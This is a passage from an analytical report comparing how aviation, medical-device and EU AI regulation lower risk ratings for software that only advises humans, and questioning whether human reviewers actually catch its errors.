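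Certification gives the clearest credit for independent instruments. When two displays disagree, a pilot knows that one is wrong but not which. A standby with its own sensors shows which one, so a misleading display combined with a failed standby is rated catastrophic. The FAA warns that a modern standby may share power supplies, air-pressure ports and other sensors with the primary displays, so the manufacturer has to show that a single fault can't make all of them show wrong information. In the earlier algebra, this requirement reduces c, the share of errors that the operator cannot see.

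Misleading attitude information is graded catastrophic if it appears on both primary displays, with a limit of one in a billion flight hours, and hazardous if it appears on only one, with a limit of one in ten million. The hazardous limit is 100 times looser. If a missed error usually destroys the aircraft, that limit meets the catastrophic target only if crews miss no more than one such error in a hundred. The Pentagon's reduction for influential software that could kill needs the same follow rate, 0.01, to be justified. Aircraft designers get their reduction only if the cockpit has a second display and a standby, but neither the aviation grade nor the Pentagon's comes with evidence that operators achieve that rate.

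Korean Air Cargo flight 8509 shows the danger of wrong information on a display. In December 1999, on the aircraft's previous flight, the Boeing 747 freighter was flying from Tashkent to Stansted, near London, when one of its inertial navigation units started sending wrong roll data to the captain's attitude display. An alarm that compares the two pilots' displays sounded. In daylight, the crew easily identified the faulty display and switched it to another source. Engineers at Stansted repaired a connector on the display but left the faulty navigation unit in place.

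The next crew took off after dark. When the captain banked left, his display didn't show the roll, and he kept turning. The comparison alarm sounded repeatedly, and the flight engineer called out the bank. The first officer's display and the standby were correct, but the first officer said nothing. The aircraft rolled to about 90 degrees and hit the ground less than a minute after take-off, killing all four people on board. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch listed both the pilots' failure to respond to the alarms and the misdirected repair among the causes.

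The two crews had the same faulty display and the same safeguards. The accident crew had an alert, an independent instrument and a second pilot who could see the correct attitude, which is most of what certification accepts as protection. The flights differed in the view from the window and the time available, so a follow rate of 0 would have been about right for the first flight and badly wrong for the second. Two flights are too few to estimate how often crews miss such errors, and newer aircraft have better alerts than a 747 of that generation. EASA now requires alerts to help the crew identify the abnormal condition and decide what to do, whereas an alarm for disagreeing displays leaves the crew to work out which one is wrong.

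Crews also have procedures for wrong data. For unreliable airspeed, SKYbrary's *Degraded Flight Instrument Display* describes the usual first steps as disconnecting the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director, then setting a known pitch and engine power. This works because a given pitch and power produce a predictable speed. But the crew has to doubt the display before starting the procedure.

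It is hard to judge in advance whether pilots will have that doubt. In its guidance on cockpit design for human performance, EASA acknowledges that compliance with requirements about human abilities is often "subject to a great deal of interpretation". A manufacturer who expects crews to notice an error can therefore argue for a lower class, and the regulator has to decide whether that expectation is realistic.

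### How EASA grades AI that assists

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines three levels of AI based on who makes the decision. At Level 1, a person makes every decision and carries out every action, and the AI helps her take in information (1A) or choose what to do (1B). At Level 2, the AI can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the AI has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or nobody involved (3B). Level 1 is advisory software, and the other two include commanding software.

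The AI level helps decide which of EASA's objectives an applicant has to meet, so software that only assists can have fewer to meet. The assurance level depends on the safety criticality of the application and the field of aviation, not on the AI level. For example, a machine-learning program that estimated the aircraft's attitude for both pilots' primary displays would be Level 1, because the pilots would still fly the aircraft. But if it misled them, the result could be catastrophic, so it would need assurance level A.

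EASA would not accept that program at present. It lacks accepted methods for showing that trained models meet the strictest objectives, so it will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in components below level B. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. It also doesn't let designers lower the assurance level of items within a machine-learning component, so they can't use the usual redundancy argument there.

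The Navy engineers' remedy of adding a human operator would not by itself lower the assurance level in aircraft certification, but manufacturers would still have an incentive to add one. If a manufacturer persuades EASA that pilots will notice bad advice, a failure condition can go from hazardous to major and the software from level B to level C, and an application that EASA would have refused becomes acceptable.

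Early products may avoid that argument. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to be for systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect traffic. The FAA's examples generally grade both the loss of a crew alert and a misleading one as major, which corresponds to level C, although the FAA notes that some misleading alerts could be more severe.

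Europe's rules for AI in aviation are still proposals. EASA published the first set, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA did not include it in the recent work it listed that September. EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, and took comments until 12 August.

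EASA does recognise overreliance, and has moved the subject from its ethics objectives to its human factors guidance (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide presentation by the agency's representative in Southeast Asia). The move is sensible because designers can change how a display presents uncertain advice, whereas an ethics assessment may end up as just a form to fill in. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust AI too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

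The paper also applies an independence test to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it is fit for purpose. If people rely on unverified output in safety-related work, the tool must be qualified to a level that matches the risk. For example, a maintenance planner who repeats an AI tool's calculation from the original inspection records could justify using an unqualified tool, but one who only reads the result and signs it could not. EASA bases this distinction on what people do with the output, so a sign-off alone is not enough. The paper does not say how an authority should check whether the planner still repeats the calculation after a year of correct results.

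## Medical software that advises clinicians: exemptions and risk classes

EASA may excuse an AI tool from formal qualification if someone independently verifies its output. US medical law applies a similar idea to whole products, with a larger exemption. Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations, such as a warning that two of a patient's drugs interact. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device.

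The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to follow its rules on quality and on reporting injuries, and many need its clearance before they can sell. Makers of software that falls outside the definition of a device have none of these duties. The advisory discount is therefore largest here, because the FDA requires no rigour of that software.

### Four criteria

To fall outside the definition, software must meet all four of these criteria, given here in plain words:

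1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables her to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and its maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

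Criterion 3 keeps software that issues commands under regulation, because a program that sets a pump isn't making a recommendation. Software that advises patients and their families also stays regulated, which makes sense because they are less able than clinicians to spot a mistake.

Criterion 1 sorts software by the data it uses, which is a poor guide to how easily a clinician can check the output. If a program marks a shadow on a chest X-ray, a radiologist can look at the same spot in seconds, yet the program is a device. A program that ranks cancer drugs by results across a database of trials can be exempt, even though an oncologist might need days to redo the comparison.

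None of the criteria concerns how badly a patient could be hurt, but Congress added two exceptions. Software that meets the legal test for the highest-risk class of device stays regulated. The health secretary can also bring other software back under regulation by a formal order, after public comment, if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The case for exempting software whose errors could kill therefore depends mostly on the fourth criterion. FDA (2026) recommends that makers identify the software's inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and show the clinician when a patient's data are missing or corrupted. In one of its examples, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs from a database of clinical studies can be exempt because its maker supplies the full study reports and explains the ranking. A similar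 program for depression treatments is a device because its maker does neither.

A clinician who reviews the basis of a program's advice is not necessarily an independent check on it. If a program's ranking leaves out an important trial, an oncologist can read every report the program supplies and still miss the error. She may also not have time to read them. If she sees 20 patients a day, spending ten minutes on the studies behind each ranking would take more than three hours.

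The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to show that their software meets the fourth criterion. At an online town hall in March, an official said that the agency had no specific recommendations for that testing (FDA transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). Makers therefore don't have to measure the follow rate f.

The same official said that software using a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. This is harder for a language model than for a program that looks up guidelines, because the model can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer. A doctor can check the answer against a linked guideline, but the model's own reasoning may contain the same mistake as its answer.

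### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The criteria have not changed since 2016, but the FDA's interpretation of them has. In September 2022, the agency issued guidance that interpreted them strictly (FDA, 2022). It replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but makers use it to judge whether they need the FDA's permission to sell their software.

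| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | Treated like a single recommendation |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
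| Automation bias | Discussed under criterion 3, with a warning about single answers | Discussed under criterion 4, without that warning |

The biggest practical change affects software that makes a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that named one antibiotic for a patient counted as a device, while one that listed several could be exempt. The 2026 guidance applies enforcement discretion to the first kind of program, meaning the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules. Its examples include software that picks a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

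Software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device, because it fails criterion 3 according to both the FDA's text and its officials. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) instead reports that such software can now count as "non-device". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that its device status lets the FDA withdraw its enforcement discretion if it sees a need.

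The condition that only one option be clinically appropriate is weaker than it looks, because it is met only when the software is right, and the clinician can't tell from the screen whether it is. If the program recommends amoxicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, the clinician needs to see an alternative, but the program has already ruled out every other choice. The FDA could judge the condition for a type of decision instead of for each patient, but National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't specify how the agency will judge it.

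The agency also changed its guidance on automation bias. In 2022, it warned that the bias may be more likely with "a single, specific, selected output or solution" than with a list of options, because users are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. The 2026 guidance drops this warning. It keeps the definition of automation bias, the two kinds of error and the point that urgency makes the bias worse, but moves them to criterion 4.

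The FDA removed its main argument against single recommendations in the same document in which it stopped enforcing its rules on many of them. It didn't explain the removal in the guidance or at the town hall. Its evidence was already thin. Cooley notes that the only source the FDA cites on automation bias is a 2004 conference paper from aerospace engineering. Because a weak citation doesn't show that automation bias is absent, it is a reason to look for better evidence, such as experiments with clinicians.

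The summaries conflict on urgent decisions because the FDA's January text was inconsistent. Cooley says the FDA considers time pressure under both criteria 3 and 4. National Law Review found one remaining reference to time pressure under criterion 3 and suggested it might be an oversight. The correction of 29 January deleted that reference, and an official confirmed in March that time pressure now counts only under criterion 4.

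The placement matters because enforcement discretion applies only to software that meets every criterion except criterion 3. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test qualifies. If it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it doesn't, because the clinician doesn't have time to consider the basis of the prediction. However, the official said that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still pass.

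The FDA also asks for less explanation than before. In 2022, it recommended a summary of the software's logic or methods. It now recommends a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user, with the most important information first. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this change as good for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. Doctors may be more likely to read a shorter explanation, but it gives sceptical doctors less information for checking the software's advice.

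### The international grid

The FDA once planned to use a finer scale. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that includes the FDA, published a framework in 2014 for grading software that is a medical device in its own right. The grade depends on how important the software's information is to the decision and how serious the patient's condition is. Category IV is the highest risk.

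| Patient's situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software counts as treating or diagnosing if someone will act on its information immediately or soon, or if it controls the treatment itself. It counts as driving clinical management if it helps with diagnosis or treatment, sorts patients by urgency or picks up early signs of disease. It counts as informing clinical management if it gives options or background that won't trigger action soon. A situation is critical if prompt and accurate action is vital to prevent death or lasting disability.

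The grid has the same shape as the Pentagon's matrix, and the reductions are similar. For a critical condition, moving from the first column to the last lowers the category by two, the same number of steps as between autonomous and influential software that could kill. But the IMDRF doesn't lower the category just because a doctor stands between the software and the patient. If she will act on the information at once, the software is still in the first column. The reduction depends on the time and other evidence that will come between the advice and the action, which is at least a rough indication of how much checking can happen.

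Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* reports that the FDA's 2019 draft planned enforcement discretion for software that informed decisions about non-serious conditions. The agency dropped the distinction between driving and informing decisions in 2022, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022). The FDA's 2026 guidance mentions the framework only as further reading.

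### Rule 11 in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the Cures Act exemption for clinicians' software. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though a doctor reads its warnings. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction warnings as an example of what can be exempt.

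Rule 11 of the Regulation sets the class of software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The default is class IIa. If such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, the class is IIb. If it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration, the class is III. A notified body, an independent certification organisation, must assess products in class IIa or higher before they are sold. Manufacturers certify most class I products themselves.

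Under this wording, a program's class is no lower when a clinician judges its advice. The insulin program from the first section would be in class III if it controlled the pump, because another rule puts closed-loop systems there. It would also be in class III if it only showed the dose to a nurse, since a decision to give 20 units an hour could kill the patient.

In practice, the class is often lower. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, translates the IMDRF grid into EU classes. Category IV becomes class III, category III becomes class IIb, and categories I and II become class IIa. This restores a lower rating for advice, which Rule 11 doesn't mention. For example, the grid puts software that informs decisions about a critical condition in class IIa. A wrong decision could be fatal, so the wording of Rule 11 would put the same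 software in class III. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to describe their software as informing decisions.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a broad revision of the Regulation that would rewrite Rule 11. Software for diagnosis or treatment would generally start in class I, with higher classes for more serious patient situations. Makers of software for mild conditions would gain most, because many could avoid a notified body. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree before the changes become law.

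### A sepsis warning and a drafted radiology report

In an example close to one the FDA uses, a hospital program reads test results and nurses' notes and alerts a doctor when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can worsen within hours. The software fails criterion 3 because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and criterion 4 because the alarm supports an urgent decision. It therefore remains a device, as it was in 2022.

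Suppose, as in a similar FDA example, that a radiologist dictates her findings from a chest scan, including a suspicious mass, and a program drafts a conclusion of probable lung cancer and recommends a biopsy. The program applies clinical guidelines to her findings, and she reviews and finalises the text. Under the 2022 reading, it would have been a regulated device because it gives a specific diagnostic output. The FDA no longer intends to regulate it. If the program read the scan itself, it would fail criterion 1 and stay regulated.

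| Product | FDA 2022 | FDA 2026 | IMDRF | EU Rule 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Device | Device | III, or IV if treatment follows at once | III on the wording, IIb or III on the guidance |
| Conclusion drafted from a radiologist's findings (possible lung cancer) | Device | Device, but the FDA does not enforce its rules | III, or II if it only informs | III on the wording, IIa or IIb on the guidance |

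The IMDRF and the EU give the radiology program and the sepsis alert the same or nearly the same risk rating, because a mistake in either could kill a patient. The FDA regulates the sepsis alert but not the radiology program, because it considers whether the clinician can check the advice. The radiologist has already seen the scan and formed a view, so if the program writes "left lung" for "right lung", she can compare that with her own findings. A doctor on a night shift who gets a sepsis alert may have no findings of their own to check it against.

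If the software's draft radiology reports are nearly always fine, the radiologist may start skimming them, and the doctor who ordered the scan may read only the report.

The FDA's criteria partly cover the follow rate but not how severe the harm could be. The wording of Rule 11 covers severity and leaves out the follow rate. The FDA's approach would be reasonable if it excluded the most dangerous advice from its exemption or required makers to measure the follow rate. Rule 11 would be more precise if manufacturers could get a lower risk class with evidence that clinicians catch the software's errors.

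### The case for the exemption

Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance thought that it regulated too much. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports their argument that the FDA had held back useful software by adding conditions that Congress never wrote. In BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent*, the lawyer Brad Thompson made that objection to the time-critical test, which he said effectively handcuffed developers and physicians. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy also complained in 2024 that the guidance departed from the Act.

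Thompson is right that the statute doesn't mention time. But its fourth criterion requires that clinicians can review the basis of the advice, and a doctor with two minutes to act can't review a set of clinical trials. The FDA's reading is a reasonable inference from that criterion, and the 2026 guidance now places it there.

Another argument is that doctors already use textbooks and journals that no regulator has approved, and are responsible for how they use them. According to Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*, Barbara Evans, who petitioned the FDA over the 2022 guidance, argued that it restricts the information doctors can use in caring for patients and therefore what they can tell those patients. The comparison with textbooks works well for a program that retrieves a guideline, but less well for one that names a treatment for a particular patient, because a textbook leaves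 the doctor to apply the information to the patient. Holding doctors responsible also settles who is to blame for a mistake, but doesn't necessarily make the mistake less likely.

The strongest argument for the exemption is that clinicians make mistakes without software too. Suppose doctors choose the wrong antibiotic for 10 patients in 100, and a program chooses wrongly for 4. If the doctors always followed the program (f = 1), six fewer patients would get the wrong drug. Regulation that keeps the program off the market for two years, or makes it too expensive for a small company to build, would hurt those patients. On this view, automation bias doesn't matter much as long as the software is better than the doctor.

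### The case against it

That argument depends on the program choosing wrongly for only 4 patients. If it chooses wrongly for 15, doctors who always follow it do worse than they would alone. The exemption would be safe if someone had shown either that the software is accurate or that clinicians catch its errors, but it frees makers from showing the FDA either one. The FDA recommends that makers describe their validation studies on the label, so a careful hospital can ask for the results, but a small clinic may not have anyone who can judge them.

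Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA's oversight of low-risk software has at times been too conservative, but they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if makers haven't validated them properly. They also criticise the FDA for making these changes without asking for public comment.

Mistakes with exempt software are also harder to find. Device makers have to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but makers of exempt software don't have to. If a program recommends the wrong drug and the doctor prescribes it, the hospital may well record a prescribing error and not mention the software. The FDA has little chance of learning that clinicians follow bad advice from a product, and little evidence to support asking the health secretary to regulate it again.

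## European law on systems that prepare or support a decision

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also excuses some software that supports decisions, but its makers will have to document their reasons and register the product in an EU database. Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Both have duties if the system is high-risk. The provider must manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible.

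### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the EU AI Act has two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where EU product law requires an outside assessment. It includes software for clinicians that Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts in class IIa or higher.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition of "safety component". AI that only assists users or adds convenience, in ways unrelated to safety, no longer counts. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does count, so a display that gives dangerous advice is still a safety component even if it is called user assistance.

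The second route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Only certain uses within each area count. In employment, for example, the list includes software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

Under Annex III, a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system falls under a listed use, because a person who approves the output doesn't change the system's purpose. The Commission treats human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, so a provider can't lower a system's rating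 "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The Commission's position is the opposite of Nagy and Miller's advice to the US Navy.

The person's role still matters in one respect, because it can help a provider show that the system does only a minor task and so qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3). The law firm Freshfields reads the draft the same way.

### The exemption

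Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes such a system as one with no impact on the substance of a decision, and thereby none on its outcome. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The European Commission illustrates them like this:

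| Condition | Example of an exempt task | Where the exemption stops |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Ranking or hiding documents, or labelling them "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Offering a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases, or replacing a finished assessment without proper human review |
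| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines | Evaluating a particular case or recommending what to do about it |

In the second and third conditions, the person has already reached a conclusion when she sees the software's output, so she can compare the two. In the first and fourth, the software may work first, and she starts from whatever it gives her. Errors are then harder for her to notice, so the case for an exemption depends on the task being so small that an error hardly matters.

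The third condition gives the software the most influence, since its comparison may lead an official to change a finished decision. The Commission therefore wants a "meaningful and comprehensive" review that goes back to the material behind the original assessment. The software also has to explain any discrepancy it flags. Together, these requirements come close to an independent check. The second condition has no such requirements, although a flagged contradiction could also lead an official to reverse her decision, so a provider of an error-flagging tool would presumably prefer to rely on the second.

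A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as performance at work, health or reliability. A program that scores job applicants does this. So does a program that evaluates recruiters to find unusual hiring decisions, which is the European Commission's example of a tool that would otherwise meet the third condition. A customs program that assesses shipments from their route and contents doesn't profile anyone, because it doesn't evaluate a person.

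For profiling systems the Act gives no advisory discount at all. The exemption matters mainly for software that sorts, searches, summarises or checks documents.

### Reading the exemption narrowly

The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the exemption narrowly because it departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. A system that meets a condition on paper still doesn't qualify if its output materially influences the decision. General information that supplements an official's own work can count as preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation can't, because the Commission assumes that it plays a decisive role.

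Providers also can't avoid a high-risk classification by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. Suppose one module extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job description, and a third writes the recruiter a note on each applicant. The first module might be exempt if sold alone, but the three together influence who gets an interview, so the Commission would treat them as one high-risk system. It applies the same rule to AI agents that work through linked actions.

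In the worked examples on recruitment, a program that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description is exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk because it helps determine who can apply successfully. Programs that check an applicant's bar membership against the official register or schedule interviews are also exempt. A tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even when recruiters can override every ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision.

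Two other examples take deference into account. In one, caseworkers at an employment agency see ranked candidates and may rely heavily on the ranking because they have so many applications. In the other, employers receive risk scores from background checks, and the scores heavily influence who advances even though the process formally includes human review. The Commission cites no measurements for either example. It makes the cautious assumption, as the FAA does with misleading displays, that people will follow what they see.

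### Who decides, and on what evidence

The provider decides whether its system is exempt before putting it on sale, and no outside body has to approve the decision. According to the European Commission, the provider's written assessment should describe the system's intended purpose and explain which listed use applies, which condition the provider relies on and why it applies, and why the system doesn't profile people. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can ask for the assessment at any time. They can also evaluate the system, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

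The conditions concern what the provider intends the system to do, and the provider writes the assessment before anyone has used the product at work. They do not require the provider to measure how often officials follow the system's advice, so it can argue that the output is only background information without testing what officials do with it.

Such a test would be feasible. Suppose officials process 1,000 applications with a tool that gets 50 wrong, and they accept 40 of the wrong results. The follow rate f is then 0.8. The provider could measure this before launch by planting known errors in a trial. Counting how often officials agree with the tool would be a poor substitute, because officials who accept all 950 correct results and 40 wrong ones agree with it 99% of the time, while those who accept only the correct results still agree 95% of the time.

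The July amendment kept the duties to document the assessment and register the system, but providers no longer have to register a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or the list of member states where they offer the system. The database will still show which condition the provider claims. The Commission encourages city councils that are thinking of buying the software to check the database, but they will have to ask the provider for the reasoning behind the claim.

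The high-risk rules on logs also do not apply to an exempt system. Those logs could help an authority compare the software's output with officials' final decisions, so the exemption removes one of the better sources of evidence on whether the system should have been exempt.

### When the rules start

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready.

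A system that a provider lawfully launches before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling further units of the same type and model. A CV-ranking program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

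The guidelines were still a draft in the autumn. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended its consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. That text won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading.

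### When the software decides what the official sees

Suppose 300 people apply for a job, and a program shows the recruiter the 30 it considers best. It makes 20 mistakes, leaving out 12 people who belong on the shortlist and including 8 who don't. The recruiter reads all 30 CVs carefully and removes 6 of the 8. The other 14 mistakes still get through, so f is 0.7. Even if she had caught all 8, f would be 0.6, because she never saw the 12 people the program wrongly left out.

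Under the European Commission's draft, this program is high-risk, so its provider couldn't use the exemption. The Commission would exempt a closely related tool that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission describes this as a narrow procedural task, although it cites the condition for preparatory tasks. If the software fails to recognise an engineering degree in a CV with an unusual layout, the applicant won't appear when a recruiter searches for engineers, and the recruiter won't see on the screen that anyone is missing.

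The argument for this exemption is that the software doesn't judge anyone. The recruiter chooses the search terms and could open every CV. Paper filing also loses documents. Requiring full high-risk documentation for every searchable database would be expensive and might push small employers back to skimming CVs, which also leads to errors. But if the recruiter only opens the CVs that the search returns, an extraction error has the same result for the applicant as a low score. Whether the tool materially influences decisions depends on how often it misses qualified people and whether recruiters look beyond the results, and a provider can measure both.

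Summaries are harder to classify. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* lists summarising documents among the functions that the draft may exempt. The Commission's reasoning on visa files points the other way. It refuses the procedural exemption to software that labels documents as more or less useful, and a summary does much the same by leaving things out. If a two-page summary of an asylum applicant's 60-page interview omits a threat to her brother, the official may never learn of it. A general summary of country conditions would be much closer to background information. Providers of software that summarises individual cases should have to show how often it omits something that would have changed the decision, and how often officials go back to the full text.

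Many officials may use a general chatbot for such work. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will consider those uses part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service won't be enough if the sales material shows it, for example by showing the chatbot sorting CVs. A deployer that adapts a general system to a listed use can also take on the provider's duties. But a clerk who pastes applications into a chatbot on his own initiative may leave no assessment, registration or other record.

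### Awareness of automation bias

For systems that remain high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions especially for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. EU legislators thus asked for extra care with advisory software, whereas the Pentagon's table lowers its grade.

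Awareness is a weak requirement, though. An official could understand automation bias and still accept 40 wrong results out of 50. The Act sets no maximum follow rate and doesn't require the provider or deployer to measure the rate. Awareness also wouldn't help the recruiter find the 12 applicants she never saw. For that, she would need a random sample of rejected CVs or another way to find the program's omissions. A provider could build in such a check under Article 14, which calls for measures suited to the risks and context, but the article doesn't require one.

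For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The two people may still make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred photograph.

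Deployers of high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A more general duty on AI literacy also covers exempt systems, but the European Union weakened it in July. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level.

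### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The word "solely" seems to leave out advisory software, because a person still makes the decision, as when a bank employee looks at a credit score and then signs the refusal.

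The Court of Justice took a different view on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sends the score to lenders. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act, so the applicant went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

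The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. The Court also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would escape Article 22, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

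SCHUFA made the usual argument for rating advisory software as lower risk, and the Court rejected it because of what lenders do with the advice. The judgment is the closest EU law comes to taking the follow rate into account. That rate isn't quite f, though, because it covers all low scores, including the correct ones. Article 22 can therefore apply to a very accurate score that lenders follow for good reasons.

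The Court didn't define "strongly". A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score meets the test, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 60% of them does. The case was about a probability that an agency calculated from personal data and passed to another organisation. The same reasoning could extend to a case summary on which an official draws strongly, but a court might see it differently because a summary contains no verdict on the person. Applying the test also requires evidence of how much the recipient relies on the output, and the people affected rarely have access to the records that would show this.

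Article 22 allows such scores if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law on scoring provided a valid authorisation. Where the contract or consent exceptions apply, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

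From December 2027, a program that scores people's creditworthiness will generally also be high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III lists that use, except for detecting fraud. Such a score is profiling, so the exemption in Article 6(3) doesn't apply. The AI Act puts duties on the provider before the sale, while Article 22 of the GDPR also gives the applicant a remedy after a refusal.

That remedy depends on a human check too, but the reviewer is better placed than the employee who first saw the score. She has the applicant's objection, in which the applicant may have explained that the unpaid bill belonged to someone else with the same name. EU data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture isn't enough. But she reviews only the cases of people who object, and an applicant who doesn't know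 that the score was wrong has little reason to object.

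## Laboratory and clinical experiments on following wrong advice

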